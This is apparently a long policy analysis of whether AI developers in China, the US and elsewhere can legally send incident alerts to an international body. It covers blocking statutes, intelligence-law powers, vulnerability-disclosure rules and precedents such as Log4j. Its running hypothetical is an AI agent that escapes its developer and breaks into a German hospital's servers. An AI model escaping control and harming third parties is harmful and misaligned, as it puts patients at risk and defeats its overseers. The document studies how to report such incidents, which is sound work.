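The ministry has published two findings under Decree 835, both against the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the European Commission investigate companies that may have received unfair support from non-EU governments. The first, on May 15, 2026, concerned Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. China Daily (2026) reports that EU inspectors visited the company's Polish and Dutch offices in April 2024 and sought employees' e-mails stored on servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law and other rules, but two European courts declined to suspend the investigation.

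The second finding came on August 19 and concerned the online retailer JD.com. Reuters' *China orders entities not to assist EU's JD.com probe* reports that the Commission was investigating JD.com's $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics retailer Ceconomy. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, China objected to cross-border demands that Chinese entities supply "extensive and unnecessary" information about their operations in China, but did not dispute the EU's jurisdiction over the takeover or try to halt the whole inquiry. China's announcement does not specify which requests it considered excessive, so suppliers, customers and banks that receive questions from the Commission must judge for themselves.

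The main lesson for alerts is that the Chinese government objected to compulsion. The JD.com finding concerns information that a foreign authority demanded under threat of penalties, whereas the Beijing developer sends its notice without being asked. The ministry's complaint about "unnecessary" information also suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that it would be more tolerant of a short request with an obvious purpose. A receiving body that wants answers from Chinese firms should therefore ask few questions and have no power to penalize firms that don't answer.

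The finding is more worrying for reports to regulators. If the Beijing developer offers its model in Europe, the Commission can demand information about the model under the EU's AI Act and fine the firm for refusing. That demand could include the log that the firm left out of its alert. The developer might then need approval under Article 36 to answer, and the Justice Ministry could condemn the demand under Decree 835. A firm that expects a voluntary alert to trigger such a demand has a reason not to send it.

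### European and American comparisons

China is not unusual in having these laws, and some of the European ones are stricter on paper.

| Law | What it forbids | Does it cover volunteered information? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval | Yes |
| China, 2021 rules and Decree 835 | Complying with, or helping to carry out, a foreign measure that officials have named | Only if it helps to carry out the measure |
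| France, law of 1968 | Giving foreign public authorities sensitive economic or technical information, or giving anyone such information as evidence for foreign proceedings | Yes |
| Switzerland, criminal code, Article 271 | Performing a foreign state's official acts on Swiss soil, including gathering some kinds of evidence | Sometimes |
| EU blocking regulation of 1996 | Complying with listed American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran | No |
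| EU, GDPR, Article 48 | Recognising or enforcing a foreign order for personal data that has no basis in an international agreement | No, but the ordinary transfer rules apply |

The French law contains two bans. One forbids disclosing economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information to a foreign public authority if that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. The other forbids disclosing evidence for use in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. This second ban depends on the purpose of the disclosure, so sending the evidence to a neutral body would not avoid it. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000 for an individual. Since 2022 French companies have had to report foreign requests to a government office for economic security, which gives its opinion within a month. A French AI developer would have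 the same reason as a Chinese one to keep its alert separate from any later lawsuit.

Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code matters because Geneva is an obvious place for a receiving body. The article covers official acts carried out for a foreign state, party or organisation. In 2021 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had given client files to the US Justice Department. The court accepted that people may submit documents they are free to dispose of, but held that third parties' confidential files have to go through official channels. By this standard, engineers in Zurich could describe their own firm's accident but could not hand over their customers' messages. The Beijing developer is not in Switzerland, so the article would not apply to its call to Geneva.

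It is also unclear whether GDPR Article 48 covers international bodies. It refers to courts and administrative authorities "of a third country", whereas the articles around it also mention international organisations, so a request from a receiving body seems to fall outside it. A voluntary alert certainly falls outside it, because Article 48 concerns only orders that require disclosure.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 36, but one of its privacy laws can similarly restrict disclosure of the activity log. The Stored Communications Act bars companies that provide communication or data-processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages. Its exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury covers disclosure only to American government bodies. If the act covers conversations with an AI system, which is not settled, the San Francisco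 developer could send the 2,000 users' messages to the FBI that morning. It would need another exception, such as the users' consent, to send them to Geneva, but it could still send everything else there.

### Why American courts order disclosure anyway

Blocking statutes have a poor record of stopping the foreign court demands that prompted them. The leading case began when a light aircraft made by the French state company Aérospatiale crashed in Iowa in 1980. The people injured sued in an American federal court and asked for documents held in France. Aérospatiale replied that French law made it a crime to supply them, and that the request should go through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which one country's courts ask another's for help.

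The Supreme Court decided in 1987 that American courts need not use the convention first. It held that a foreign blocking statute does not remove a court's power to order disclosure, and told judges to weigh the interests on both sides case by case. Judges consider how important the documents are to the lawsuit, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it could be obtained another way, and how much either outcome would damage the interests of the two countries. Lower courts often also consider the hardship to the firm and whether it has acted in good faith.

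In practice this balance usually favours disclosure. Judges see the American interest in a fair trial directly, but they hear about the foreign interest from a company that would rather not produce the documents. The treaty route is also slow, since China's entry with the HCCH gives 6 to 12 months for carrying out a request. And judges doubt that the foreign state will punish a firm that complies with the American order. France's best-known conviction under its blocking statute, in 2007, ended in a €10,000 fine. American courts can impose far larger penalties. In 2019 one imposed penalties of $50,000 a day on three Chinese banks that refused to produce records about North Korean transactions.

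American judges have also interpreted Chinese law in ways that avoid a conflict with American law. CTILS describes a case involving the Chinese rule that a company must get people's consent before sending their information abroad. The rule has an exception for legal duties, and the court held that this exception covered a duty to produce evidence under American law. Chinese lawyers criticised the decision.

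European authorities make even less allowance for foreign secrecy laws, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026). When Chinese banks withheld loan documents in earlier trade cases, the Commission assumed the missing facts were unfavorable, and EU courts upheld this approach. Geopolitechs expects the new Chinese findings to give companies a clearer reason for refusing, but doubts that European courts will accept that reason.

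### A channel with no court behind it

Blocking statutes fail when a court puts enough pressure on a company, but this record does not mean that a firm with an urgent alert can ignore them. The banks that faced fines of $50,000 a day could tell officials in Beijing that they had no choice, and any government would find it awkward to ruin its own company for yielding. A developer that sends an alert does so by choice, so it could not use that defense.

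Court-ordered disclosure may even make the home government stricter. If American judges will order disclosure of anything within their reach, Chinese officials have good reason to keep the information in China. They would look hardest at the log and the account of the escape, which a hospital's lawyers would most want.

On the other hand, an alert with no court behind it is unlike the situations these laws were written for. A body that cannot compel, try or fine anyone does not look much like a judicial or law-enforcement institution, and a firm that sends an unrequested warning is not carrying out a foreign measure. This argument is strong enough that a careful lawyer could let the notice and the protective indicators go to such a body, provided that its rules keep them from prosecutors. The lawyer would probably want approval before releasing the log and the explanation of the escape. The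 two findings against the EU give some support to the view that officials will stretch these laws as relations worsen, but both concerned compulsory demands, so they are weak evidence about how Beijing would treat a firm that volunteers information.

A legal duty to report would give the firm the excuse it lacks if the duty came from an agreement that China had joined. The duty would then fall under China's own commitments, and the Justice Ministry could hardly call compliance submission to a foreign power. If Washington or Brussels imposed the duty, it would look like another foreign demand, and Beijing could add it to the list of measures that nobody may obey.

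## Can a state compel, read or silence a report? Intelligence and secrecy-order powers

A firm could comply with every rule on data, technology and foreign authorities and still have an intelligence officer ask to see its alert first. Intelligence powers work through orders to individual firms, which often have to keep those orders secret, so the duty officer who receives the alert can't tell whether such an order exists.

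### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn of. An April 2018 amendment left this article unchanged. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for necessary help, though English translations differ on whether the agencies "request" or "demand" it. Officers with the right papers may enter restricted sites, question people and examine or take files. They may also requisition communications equipment and buildings, but must return them and pay for their use.

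Some articles protect firms. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Agencies may not leak trade secrets or personal information. Article 27 gives anyone the right to report abuses, requires that they be told the result, and forbids retaliation. But it does not let a firm refuse a demand while officials consider its complaint.

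A person who obstructs intelligence work can receive a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and the agency may recommend that their employer dismiss them. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, prosecutors can bring charges. Leaking state secrets about intelligence work carries similar penalties.

The law does not expressly let an agency stop a firm from reporting its own accident, which is neither an intelligence secret nor a work secret. But if an officer from the agency arrives at 11:00, copies the activity log and takes an interest in the unpatched flaw, the visit itself is probably secret, and the officer could ask the firm to cooperate by holding back its alert. If the firm then sent the alert that evening, it could not tell the receiving body why it was late.

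### The dispute over the law's reach

Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese law enforcement, published the best-known critical reading of the law within weeks of its passage. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) argues that the law shifts people's duties from "defense" to "offense". The 2014 counter-espionage law mainly required firms and citizens to prevent spying on China, whereas the new law requires them to help China gather intelligence. Tanner accepts that officers could already enter premises and inspect files under earlier laws. The greater concern is that the new law never defines "intelligence" and links it to a concept of national security broad enough to include economic and technological matters.

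Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University disagrees, arguing that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, who edits the translation site China Law Translate, also doubts that legislators meant Article 7 to make people actively collect information. He thinks the best guide to what the agencies may seek is Article 11, which concerns foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security or interests. An AI agent that escapes by accident and attacks a German hospital doesn't fit that description well, so on Daum's reading an intelligence agency would have a weak claim to the log unless it suspected foreign sabotage.

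Daum and Tanner also differ on whether a firm may decline to help. Daum points out that the penalties apply only to obstruction, and that the words "in accordance with law" may make the limits in other statutes apply, such as those in the privacy law. Tanner objects that the law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help, and gives no one an explicit right to refuse.

The law's reach abroad became a commercial problem for Huawei, the telecommunications company, when Western governments considered excluding its equipment. The Financial Times reported that Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the American communications regulator. The firm's lawyers argued that the authorities could not compel Huawei to install back doors or spyware in its products, and that the law did not apply to its subsidiaries and employees outside China.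 Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice foreign minister, accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work, but said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions how independent this advice was, since Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei's publicity also cited a review by the British firm Clifford Chance, but that review stated that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. These are good reasons to be sceptical of Zhong Lun's opinion, but they do not show that it misreads the law. Carlsson's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a brief for Sweden's national centre on China, does dispute its reading. The brief argues that the law can cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, because the parent can instruct them to cooperate. The law also covers foreign companies' operations in China, though not their parents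 abroad.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, studied the Zhong Lun opinion in detail and found it unconvincing. His wider objection, reported in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, is that China's government "does not recognize any limits" to its power. The government can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution, and national statutes give little indication of what a provincial or city government might demand.

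Most of the other writers agree with Clarke about what happens in practice. Daum thinks a firm would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 means. Carlsson says the law confirms an existing practice, and that power relations and custom make refusal difficult. Cory concedes that Daum may be right about the text but considers this secondary, because China has no independent court to restrain the agencies and does not require anyone to disclose when the agencies have obtained a company's data.

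The real disagreements are therefore about the text: whether the duty exists before an agency asks for help, whether declining counts as obstruction, and whether the law covers subsidiaries. The question about subsidiaries would matter if the Beijing developer sent its alerts from an office in Singapore. The duty officer should assume that a firm in Beijing can't refuse a determined security service.

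A Chinese official may be able to delay a report without using the intelligence law. *TikTok's Identity Crisis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes the Communist Party committee inside ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Company law provides for such committees without specifying their role, but the Party's constitution requires those in private companies to carry out its policies. A committee secretary could suggest delaying an alert in conversation, without leaving a written record.

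None of this shows how often the state makes such requests. Cory acknowledges that public evidence cannot establish whether Beijing deliberately uses its companies' expansion abroad to collect foreign data. Similarly, nobody outside the Chinese government knows how its intelligence officers would treat an alert.

### What the United States can compel or keep secret

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the American power most likely to affect a receiving body. It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, and compel American communications companies to help. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve each target. The law permits the government to target international organisations. A 2010 certification that Edward Snowden leaked allowed the National Security Agency (NSA)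 to gather intelligence about the World Bank and the International Atomic Energy Agency, among others. If a receiving body in Geneva used an American e-mail provider, the NSA could probably read the Beijing developer's alert there.

The Section 702 surveillance authority lapsed in June 2026, two months after its April expiry date. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reports that Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Existing court orders still allow collection until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

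Supporters hoped in November to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until 2027. A revised law would probably do little for the duty officer in Geneva, because the reform that privacy advocates most want is a warrant requirement, which would mainly protect Americans whose messages turn up in the collection.

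National security letters are narrower, covering subscriber details and similar records but not the contents of messages. The FBI can issue one without a judge, and can add a secrecy order if a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause certain kinds of harm. Suppose the FBI sent the San Francisco developer a letter, with a secrecy order, about an account it suspected of helping the agent escape. The firm could still report the escape, the captured servers and the malicious packages, but not the letter. Answering the question "have the police contacted you?" might also break the law.

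The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or other order, even if the data is stored abroad. A receiving body that kept its alerts with an American cloud company therefore could not protect them just by choosing a European data centre. It would need legal immunity, or encryption with keys that only it held. The act also permits agreements that let foreign police demand data directly from American companies, and Britain and Australia have signed them.

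The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the closest American law to a ban on technical disclosure. If a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly, and about 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Violating one can bring two years in prison. However, because the act applies to inventions in patent applications, it could keep a novel method for controlling agents out of the fourth layer of an alert, but it gives officials no power to withhold the time of an escape or a list of servers.

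An American official who wanted to suppress the notice itself would struggle to find a statute that allowed it. Classification rules cover information that the government owns or controls, and courts strongly presume that orders forbidding speech in advance are unconstitutional. The official could still call the company and ask it to wait. A developer might well agree if it depends on government contracts and remembers how quickly the June 2026 order took two Anthropic models off the market.

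### British technical capability notices

A technical capability notice requires a communications company to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company applied. A minister issues the notice, and a senior judge acting as a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists. The law defines communications companies broadly and applies to foreign firms with British customers, so it may well cover an AI developer that runs a messaging or chat service.

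In the best-known case, journalists reported in early 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and challenged the order before a specialist tribunal, which refused the government's request to keep the basic facts of the case secret. After American protests, Britain reportedly replaced the order with one limited to British users.

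An alerting channel can rely on a company's encryption only while the company is free to leave it intact. A receiving body in London would be safer if it ran its own encryption and kept the keys.

### Judges, challenges and published counts

| Power | Who approves it | Can the firm contest it? | Can the firm publish how often it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, National Intelligence Law | The agencies, under state rules | It can complain to officials; the law provides no court challenge | No provision allows it, and leaking intelligence secrets is punishable |
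| US, Section 702 | A court approves the programme's rules, not each target | Yes, before the same special court | Only in broad ranges |
| US, national security letter | The FBI | Yes; if the firm objects to secrecy, the government must go to court within 30 days | Only in broad ranges |
| US, warrant reaching data abroad (CLOUD Act) | A judge | Yes | Usually, in exact numbers |
| US, Invention Secrecy Act | The patent office, at a defence agency's request | It can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation | The patent office releases national totals |
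| UK, technical capability notice | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Yes, by asking for a review and before a tribunal | Not without the minister's permission |

The right to contest an order is less useful than the table suggests. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order under the law that preceded Section 702 and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Most of the court file stayed secret until 2014. Twitter sued that year for permission to publish exact counts of national security demands, and lost on appeal in 2023.

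But these cases happened, and the public eventually learned about them. A Chinese firm could not bring an equivalent case, because the law has no provision for staying a demand or suing over one. Tanner made the same contrast in 2017, when several American companies were already challenging national security letters and their secrecy clauses in court. Cory adds that large American cloud companies publish detailed reports on government requests, while none of the major Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia does. Congress also allowed Section 702, a major intelligence authority, to lapse after a public argument, and it is hard to imagine China's legislature doing the same.

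Foreign recipients have less reason than Americans to rely on American safeguards. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States, partly because Section 702 did not limit the surveillance of foreigners enough or give them an effective remedy. The EU accepted a replacement in 2023, after the United States created a new body to hear complaints. That remedy was negotiated for Europeans, so an emergency team in Brazil, for example, would not automatically benefit from it.

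### If a state delays or edits an outgoing alert

The notice is the layer most vulnerable to tampering, because outsiders can't quickly check what it says about the accident. An official might delete Brazil from the list of affected countries, change the time of discovery from 09:40 to the afternoon to hide a delay, or replace "still spreading" with "contained". Altering the indicators would achieve less, because defenders can test them, but a day's delay would do almost as much damage.

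Reporting quickly is the firm's best protection. China's incident rules may require the Beijing developer to inform the authorities by 13:40, but it could do so well before then if its staff already had a short form and permission to use it. It could send the same text to the receiving body and to the national emergency teams in Germany and Brazil at the same time. An official who intervened later would have to persuade several recipients to ignore what they had already read.

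A digital signature would show that nobody had changed the message after the firm signed it, but not whether an official had dictated it. For a better check, the firm could publish a hash of its log at 09:55. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the file, and it does not reveal the contents. If the firm released the log three weeks later, investigators could recompute the hash and see whether anyone had altered the log since 09:55. This works only if the firm publishes the hash before the official arrives.

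The victims' records provide a check that no home government controls. If the German hospital group recorded the first strange log-in at 03:00 and the notice gave 08:00 as the time of the escape, the notice would be wrong, deliberately or not. A receiving body should therefore collect reports from victims as well as developers. If a firm's alert never arrived, the body would still not learn of the attack unless someone outside the firm noticed it.

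### If a state reads an incoming alert and exploits the flaw

The danger here is mainly in the third layer. Suppose the San Francisco developer describes the unpatched flaw to the receiving body, which forwards the description to every member firm. An intelligence agency asks one member for a copy and can then use it to break into servers that haven't been patched, starting with those on the list of captured machines.

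Article 14 of China's intelligence law allows agencies to request a firm's help, and Article 7 requires the firm to keep the request secret. Some evidence suggests that Chinese agencies have exploited flaws that companies reported to the Chinese authorities. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published on the Canadian government's website, says the law makes clear that the agencies support Party rule and the state's economic interests. An officer could use this to justify reading an alert for commercial secrets as well as for ways into foreign networks.

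Excluding Chinese-owned firms would not close this route. The American counterintelligence centre NCSC (2023) warned that China's laws may compel Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to assist its intelligence services. Carlsson adds that the Chinese authorities can pressure people abroad through their relatives or property in China, whatever their citizenship.

American agencies also collect and use software flaws. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. The NSA used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers stole and published its tool for exploiting it. In May 2017, a malicious program built with that tool disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. So a Beijing developer would have a sensible reason to hesitate before describing a flaw in an e-mail that American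 agencies might read.

The most effective remedy is again to send the description only to the program's maker until a fix exists. Meanwhile, the receiving body could circulate advice such as "disable remote file uploads". Skilled attackers can learn something from such advice, but much less than from a description detailed enough to repeat the break-in.

If some specialists must have the description earlier, the body could word each copy slightly differently so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. That might deter a firm from passing on the document, but it would not reveal an agency that secretly read it and used what it learned.

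### If a state plants a false alert

A government could instruct a firm to report an accident that never happened, or impersonate the firm. The false alert might list a rival's servers as captured so that defenders abroad would disconnect them, or include a detection signature that matches a harmless, widely used program. Installing a protective file without testing it can disable the computers it is meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

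A state that had deliberately attacked the hospital could also disguise the attack by having a developer report that an agent had escaped. The indicators would be accurate and would help the hospital, but the claim that the attack was an accident would be a lie. This would damage the channel more than an invented incident would, because it would give governments a reason to disbelieve every later notice.

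Impersonation is fairly easy to prevent. The receiving body can register a telephone number and a signing key for each firm in advance, and call back before it circulates anything. A firm compelled by its government to send a false report would pass these checks, so the body also needs evidence from another source. It could test detection signatures on ordinary computers before releasing them, and ask a hosting company to confirm that at least one listed server was behaving strangely. Until it has that evidence, it could recommend only steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking an address for a day. These checks take time, but testing a signature might take an hour, which is tolerable when a false one could switch off a hospital's own software.

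If the firm says the attack was an accident, the body should pass that on as the firm's own account and not endorse it until it has the log. Lying is riskier for a state that knows investigators will compare the log with the victims' records, but a capable intelligence service could forge both the log and its hash before publishing either.

American and British law give officials less basis than Chinese law for compelling a false warning. A Section 702 order or a capability notice concerns access to communications and would not let an official dictate such a warning. American courts would probably treat the demand as unconstitutional compelled speech. China's law does not define "support", so an officer could at least claim that it includes sending a message.

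Governments can also deceive people without compelling anyone. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and rigged many of the machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. Customers had trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral.

### Whether compelled assistance rules out Chinese firms alone

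A channel that excluded every firm whose government could secretly compel its help would have to exclude American and British firms too, because American Section 702 orders and British capability notices are both compulsory and secret. Chinese officials could not be expected to accept a rule that excluded firms subject to Article 7 but overlooked these powers.

A rule based on oversight would separate the countries better. American and British firms can go before a judge, and their disputes with the government sometimes become public. Chinese firms have no comparable protection, and the informal power that Clarke describes makes the gap wider than a comparison of statutes suggests. Foreign recipients therefore have good reason to trust a Beijing firm's unsupported word less and to be more careful about what they send it. But the difference is one of degree, and it is smaller for someone in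 Brazil, whom American courts were not set up to protect.

It also doesn't follow that a Chinese firm should be barred from sending alerts. The German hospital can use the indicators wherever they come from, and would be worse off if the channel refused them. The danger that an agency will exploit a flaw comes from the information a firm receives through the channel. A channel could therefore accept notices and indicators from any developer but, among member firms, Chinese or American, give descriptions of unpatched flaws only to the one that has to repair the program.

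## What firms have disclosed abroad so far, and what followed

As the laws are written, the Beijing developer can send a foreign body at least its notice and probably its protective indicators, and the San Francisco developer can send more. Yet there seems to be no public record of an AI developer in either country warning an international body about an accident. Fear of the law could explain this, or habit could, since a firm that has never told such a body anything is unlikely to start during an emergency. The closest precedent is the reporting of software flaws, which researchers have disclosed to the software's makers since the 1990s, often across borders.

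### China's 2021 rules on software flaws

Three Chinese government bodies issued rules on flaws in network products (hardware or software) in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. Under Article 7, a company that provides such a product must report any flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The report must give the product's version and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach. The ministry's platform passes the information to the police and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. *Dragon tails* (2022), a study by Scott, Brackett and colleagues for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, includes a translation of Article 7.

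Article 9 bans publishing an unpatched flaw or describing it to any foreigner except the product's maker, so it probably keeps the flaw out of an alert to a receiving body. According to The Record, researchers can negotiate exceptions and publish with the ministry's approval. During major national events, publishing any flaw requires the consent of the Ministry of Public Security.

It is less clear whether the Beijing developer would have to tell the ministry, because its agent broke in through someone else's program. If the developer builds that program into its own product, it must notify the maker immediately and probably has to inform the ministry too. If it only uses the program, Article 10 encourages a report but doesn't require one. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a later Atlantic Council study, reads the duty more broadly, as covering flaws in products that a company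 uses. Scott and colleagues suspect that the vagueness is partly deliberate, since it lets officials enforce the rules when it suits them.

The rules set a deadline for telling the ministry, but they do not say that the ministry must hear before the maker does.

### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

The best-known test came within three months. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, e-mailed the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. By one estimate, the flaw left a tenth of the world's digital systems open to attack. By December 9, Chen had warned Apache in a second e-mail that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, the ministry learned of the flaw from a third party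 on December 9.

Two weeks later the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing threat intelligence. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that the ministry would then reassess the partnership based on the company's corrective measures. The newspaper said losing the ministry's support could hurt the cloud business, but specific losses were hard to determine.

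Chinese media reported that the ministry punished Alibaba for failing to report the flaw to it. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) also mentions an accusation that the company did not promptly address the flaw. The punishment was not for Chen's e-mail to Apache, which the 2021 rules allowed because Apache maintains Log4j. Alibaba could have sent Apache the same message on the day it did and still met the deadline if it had also reported the flaw to the ministry by November 26.

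Scott and colleagues take a darker view, that the ministry appears to have punished a company for following best practice, or something close to it. That is also a fair description of how the case would look to other firms. A cautious lawyer who read the news in December 2021 would have told engineers to call the ministry before e-mailing anyone else.

The case is weaker evidence about the rules. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract than on the rules. If so, a developer with no such contract would have had less to lose. Alibaba was also in trouble with the government for other reasons, and had received a $2.8 billion antitrust fine that April.

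### Whether Chinese researchers stopped reporting

Scott and colleagues tested whether the rules had scared Chinese researchers away from reporting flaws to foreign companies. They looked for a decline in the public credits that Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5 give to people who report flaws. They checked July 2020, when a draft of the reporting duty appeared; July 2021, when the government published the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

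Credits to Chinese organisations did not change significantly at Apple or VMware. F5 had not credited any identifiable Chinese organisation before the rules, and Red Hat's credits had dropped in 2017, too early for the rules to be the cause. Only Microsoft's credits fell at a relevant time, from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. The forecast average after that date, based on earlier months and on reports from other countries, was about 27 a month, but the actual average was about 11.

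Nearly all of the drop came from one security company, Qihoo 360, which had 691 credits before July 2020 and 11 afterwards. The United States had put Qihoo on the Entity List on June 5, 2020. Two other Chinese companies, DBAPP and Venustech, more than doubled their credits in the later period. Microsoft also cut some of its rewards for reporting flaws that summer, but the relevant cut came ten days after Qihoo's reports had nearly stopped.

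American law therefore probably did more than Chinese law to cut off this source of warnings. Qihoo did not need an American licence to send Microsoft a report, but Microsoft's engineers may have needed one to discuss the details in reply, because the American exemptions for vulnerability disclosure do not lift the restrictions on listed firms.

Credits are an imperfect measure of reports. Microsoft's unattributed credits rose by about as much as its Chinese credits fell, so it may have stopped naming Qihoo for some months. The forecast used a single predictor, and the data ended within a year of the rules taking effect, perhaps before many of the flaws the rules covered had become public. Still, the study documents hundreds of cases in which Chinese companies told a foreign firm directly about a danger. In 2021, researchers in China received about $4.2 million, or 10% of what American companies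 paid for such reports through one platform.

### Where the ministry's copy goes

A Chinese company can satisfy the rules by reporting a flaw to both the maker and the ministry, but the ministry may share the report much more widely. Cary and Del Rosso pieced together how this sharing works from official documents, procurement records, a user guide and the membership lists of the government's databases. The ministry shares flaws with CNCERT/CC, which runs its own database for partner organisations. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

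The intelligence service also has a separate database, and 151 companies supply it with flaws. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that these companies must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that the service had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. The database's operators then removed its historical data from the website.

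Cary and Del Rosso show who can receive the ministry's reports, but they do not trace any of those reports to an attack. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use the platform, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time, so the researchers could not confirm which companies can read the reports. If many security companies can, the system may help Chinese defenders detect attacks before a fix exists.

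Foreign makers seem to benefit less. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing these flaws to the makers, the makers would have released fixes and the database could have published the entries. One foreign firm told Cary and Del Rosso that it had submitted flaws in its own products and received no reports from other researchers in return. This evidence is suggestive, but the database may also have published fewer flaws because researchers reported fewer.

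### Microsoft's thinner warnings

Microsoft gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products so that they can protect their customers sooner. At least a dozen Chinese companies took part and received information at least 24 hours before Microsoft released a fix to the public. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, reports that Microsoft sent participants three notices about a flaw in its SharePoint software between June 24 and July 7, the day attacks on SharePoint servers began. Hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, and Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored groups. In 2025 Microsoft restricted Chinese companies' access to the early details because of the risk that Chinese hackers would learn of flaws before a fix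 existed.

Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft then changed what it sends to participants in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". These participants now get a more general written description of a flaw instead of code that demonstrates it, and only when the fix comes out.

Nobody has published proof that a Chinese participant leaked the SharePoint flaw. Microsoft's spokesperson cited "multiple working theories on the cause", so FDD goes too far in saying that the restriction appears to confirm a leak. Microsoft had earlier grounds for suspicion, though. In 2012 it accused a Chinese participant of breaking a confidentiality agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking flaws in its Exchange e-mail servers before a global hacking campaign. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thought the company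 also felt pressure to act because Chinese operations were drawing so much attention.

Microsoft based the restriction on a legal duty rather than on proven misconduct, so Chinese companies that had done nothing wrong lost their early warning because their government might demand a copy. An international body that receives alerts could face demands for a similar restriction from its other members, who might refuse to share details of flaws if Chinese firms took part. The body could respond as Microsoft did, by keeping the Chinese companies in the programme but sending them less detail.

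### What AI companies publish

AI developers have a shorter record of disclosure, and it depends heavily on what one counts. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks. To be counted, a company had to publish an account of such risks involving its products, services or consumers. If the thirty were split evenly between the two countries, 60% would be nine firms.

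The review is part of a campaign that argues an American-led "open world" must win the AI race, and the result suits that argument. The count may well be right, but a test of voluntary publication favours companies that already issue regular reports about misuse, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It would give a score of zero to a company that reported everything to its regulator but published none of it.

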